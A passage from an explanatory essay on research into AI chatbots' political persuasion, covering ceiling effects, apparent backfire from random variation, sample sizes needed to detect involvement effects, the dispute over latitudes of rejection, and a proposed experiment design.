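Hackenburg and colleagues recorded how important each participant considered the issue and how confident they were in their view. They gave these ratings to some models for personalisation, and controlled for them when selecting especially persuasive conversations as training material. But their supplement includes no analysis of whether either rating changed the persuasive effect. The researchers have published aggregated data and code, but no later analysis seems to have tested this.

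Comparing individual stances instead would be difficult. In the second and third experiments, only 5% of participants, about 2,370 people, were in the control group. That is fewer than four per stance, so an apparent backfire on a single issue could come from one or two unusual answers.

### Ceiling effects and hidden backfire

The experiments on voters show how a scale's upper limit can make people seem resistant to persuasion. Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, and the median answer was already 100%. Among people who started below 100%, talking to their own candidate's chatbot instead of the rival's raised this likelihood by 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. Among those who started at 100%, the effects were 0.8 and 0.5 points. The smaller effects don't show that committed voters are harder to influence, because people who started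 at 100% could not give a higher answer.

The limit of a scale can also make persuasion appear to backfire. In Canada, Carney supporters who started at 100 were 1.2 points less likely to vote after talking to a pro-Carney chatbot, while those who started lower were 5.4 points more likely to vote. Much of the drop is probably random variation, which can only lower a score of 100.

A chatbot that argues against each person's view leaves room for opinions to move, but the same random variation can then look like persuasion, as it may have done in Walter's trial on immigration. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people in which the model opposed the participant's first answer unless that answer was between 40 and 60, in which case its side was chosen at random. The paper therefore cautions that its before-and-after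 changes do not cleanly estimate persuasion. This problem does not affect its comparison between people who received a warning about AI persuasion and people who did not.

An average can also hide people who moved away from the chatbot's position, as the results for opponents of British policies might. But some people's answers would move away by chance. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, people's answers were very stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between before and after. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, first opinions had a standard deviation of 25.7 points on a 100-point scale. If we combine the two figures, the random difference between a person's two answers has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Even if a chatbot moved everyone's opinion 9.4 points toward its position, about one in seven people would still appear to have moved away. The number of people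 who appear to move away is evidence of backfire only if it is higher than we would expect from this random variation.

### How many people would a test need?

Suppose an experiment has N participants, half of whom talk to a persuasive chatbot, and opinions have a standard deviation of σ. The margin of error depends on the standard error, which is:

- 2σ/√N for the overall persuasive effect;
- 4σ/√N for the difference between the effects in two equal groups, such as more and less involved people.

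Detecting a difference half the size of the overall effect takes 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people, because the signal-to-noise ratio is only a quarter as high and errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

The statistician Andrew Gelman popularised this rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He asks readers to imagine 1,000 studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect. By the arithmetic above, only about 100 of them would find a significant difference between the groups. Nearly all of those would exaggerate the difference by a factor of at least 2.8, because a smaller estimate would not be significant. A single small study that finds a striking effect of involvement is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect is.

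If a typical chatbot study has the same standard deviation (25.7 points) and average effect (9.4 points) as the *Science* experiments, it needs about 235 people to detect that effect with 80% reliability. Detecting a 4.7-point difference in the effect between more and less involved people takes about 3,750 people if the two groups are the same size, and about 10,400 if only one person in ten is highly involved.

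Many studies are far smaller. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared human and AI persuaders with 200 participants, 50 in each of four groups. None was a control group. Even if one had been, comparing it with another group could reliably reveal an effect of involvement only if the persuasive effect differed by about 29 points between more and less involved participants, three times the average effect in the *Science* experiments.

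Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for people's first answers. If everyone's answers were as stable as those in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, researchers would need about 440 people instead of 3,750. The actual reduction is smaller because talking to a chatbot changes people's answers by different amounts. The ratio stays 16 to 1 if the adjustment helps both estimates equally.

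The *Science* experiments are large enough even without this adjustment. If researchers split the participants in the second and third experiments in half by rated importance, they could reliably detect a gap of about 3 points. The importance ratings are an imperfect measure, but analysing them would cost far less than a new experiment.

### Is the latitude of rejection a by-product of the scale?

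Measuring latitudes would not settle everything, because psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what a wide latitude of rejection means. Markley imagined three equally tolerant people. Each accepts statements one step from their anchor, leaves open those two or three steps away, and rejects everything further. On a list of nine equally spaced statements, they would answer as follows.

| Anchor | Accepted | Left open | Rejected |
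|---|---|---|---|
| A (extreme) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E (middle) | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The person at A rejects more than twice as many statements as the person at E, but only because more of the list is far from A. If researchers use the number of rejected statements to measure involvement, people with extreme views will look more involved even when they aren't.

Markley tried counting the steps from a person's anchor to the first statement they rejected, which gives four for all three people. But this works only if the steps are the same size, and the difference between A and B may not be as large as the one between D and E. He concluded that researchers should compare latitudes only among people with the same anchor.

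Carolyn Sherif replied that her group had never assumed equal steps. She added that nobody has to reject a statement just because it is far from their own view, and that highly involved people also reject many statements when they receive them in random order and sort them into their own piles. These points don't fully answer Markley, because people at one end of an issue still have more statements far from their view, whatever order they read them in.

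Her evidence about moderates is stronger. Under Markley's rule, a tolerant person at E rejects two statements, so the spacing of the list can't explain why many moderates rejected five or more. People who rejected at least five statements also judged political messages differently from people who rejected fewer, in a comparison that included both moderates and extremists.

So raw counts probably exaggerate how involved extremists are, but differences between people with the same anchor are still informative. Sherif and colleagues later found such differences in their own studies. Even so, a persuasion experiment should follow Markley's advice. Otherwise its "involved" group will contain more extremists, who also start further from an opposing message, and the experiment will again mix the effects of involvement and distance.

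### A workable experiment

A better test would combine the old booklets with a chatbot:

1. Participants name their core issue and choose a peripheral one. For each, they mark which of nine ordered statements they accept and reject. They also rate their opinion from 0 to 100, their certainty and how much the issue matters to their identity, and take a short quiz on it.
2. A week later, a computer randomly picks one of the two issues and a statement two, four or six steps from the person's anchor. The chatbot argues for that statement. A control group talks about something unrelated.
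3. Participants mark where on the list they think the chatbot stood. They then rate their opinion and fill in the booklet again, immediately and a month later.

A language model could write the statements for thousands of core issues, but other people would need to check the order of the statements. Some participants should skip the first booklet, in case sorting statements makes people defend their answers. People with anchors near the middle could not receive a statement six steps away, which is another reason to compare only people with the same anchor.

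Randomising the distance between the chatbot's position and the participant's would separate the effect of distance from the effect of opposition, and testing three distances could reveal a point beyond which persuasion weakens. Asking participants where the chatbot stood would reveal any contrast effect, in which people judge a position to be further from their own than it is. Repeating the booklets would show whether participants' latitudes re-centre as their opinions change.

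The most informative comparison would be between people like Maria and Tomas, who have the same anchor but different latitudes of rejection. Maria has left D and F open, for example, while Tomas has rejected both. If people like Tomas consistently move less, latitudes predict a difference that distance doesn't. If both groups move equally, the rival rule can explain the result without latitudes. Researchers can't assign latitudes at random, so they would also have to compare people with similar quiz scores, in case people like Tomas simply know more about the subject.

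The experiment should also measure an action, such as signing a petition, because involvement might affect opinions and actions differently. The chatbot's instructions had different effects on the two in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Under the earlier assumptions, a study would need about 7,500 participants, split equally among the three distances and the control conversation, to detect a gap of 4.7 points between core and peripheral issues at any one distance. Comparing people with the same anchor would require more participants, and adjusting for first answers would require fewer. A sample of 7,500 is about a tenth of the number of times people took part in the *Science* experiments.
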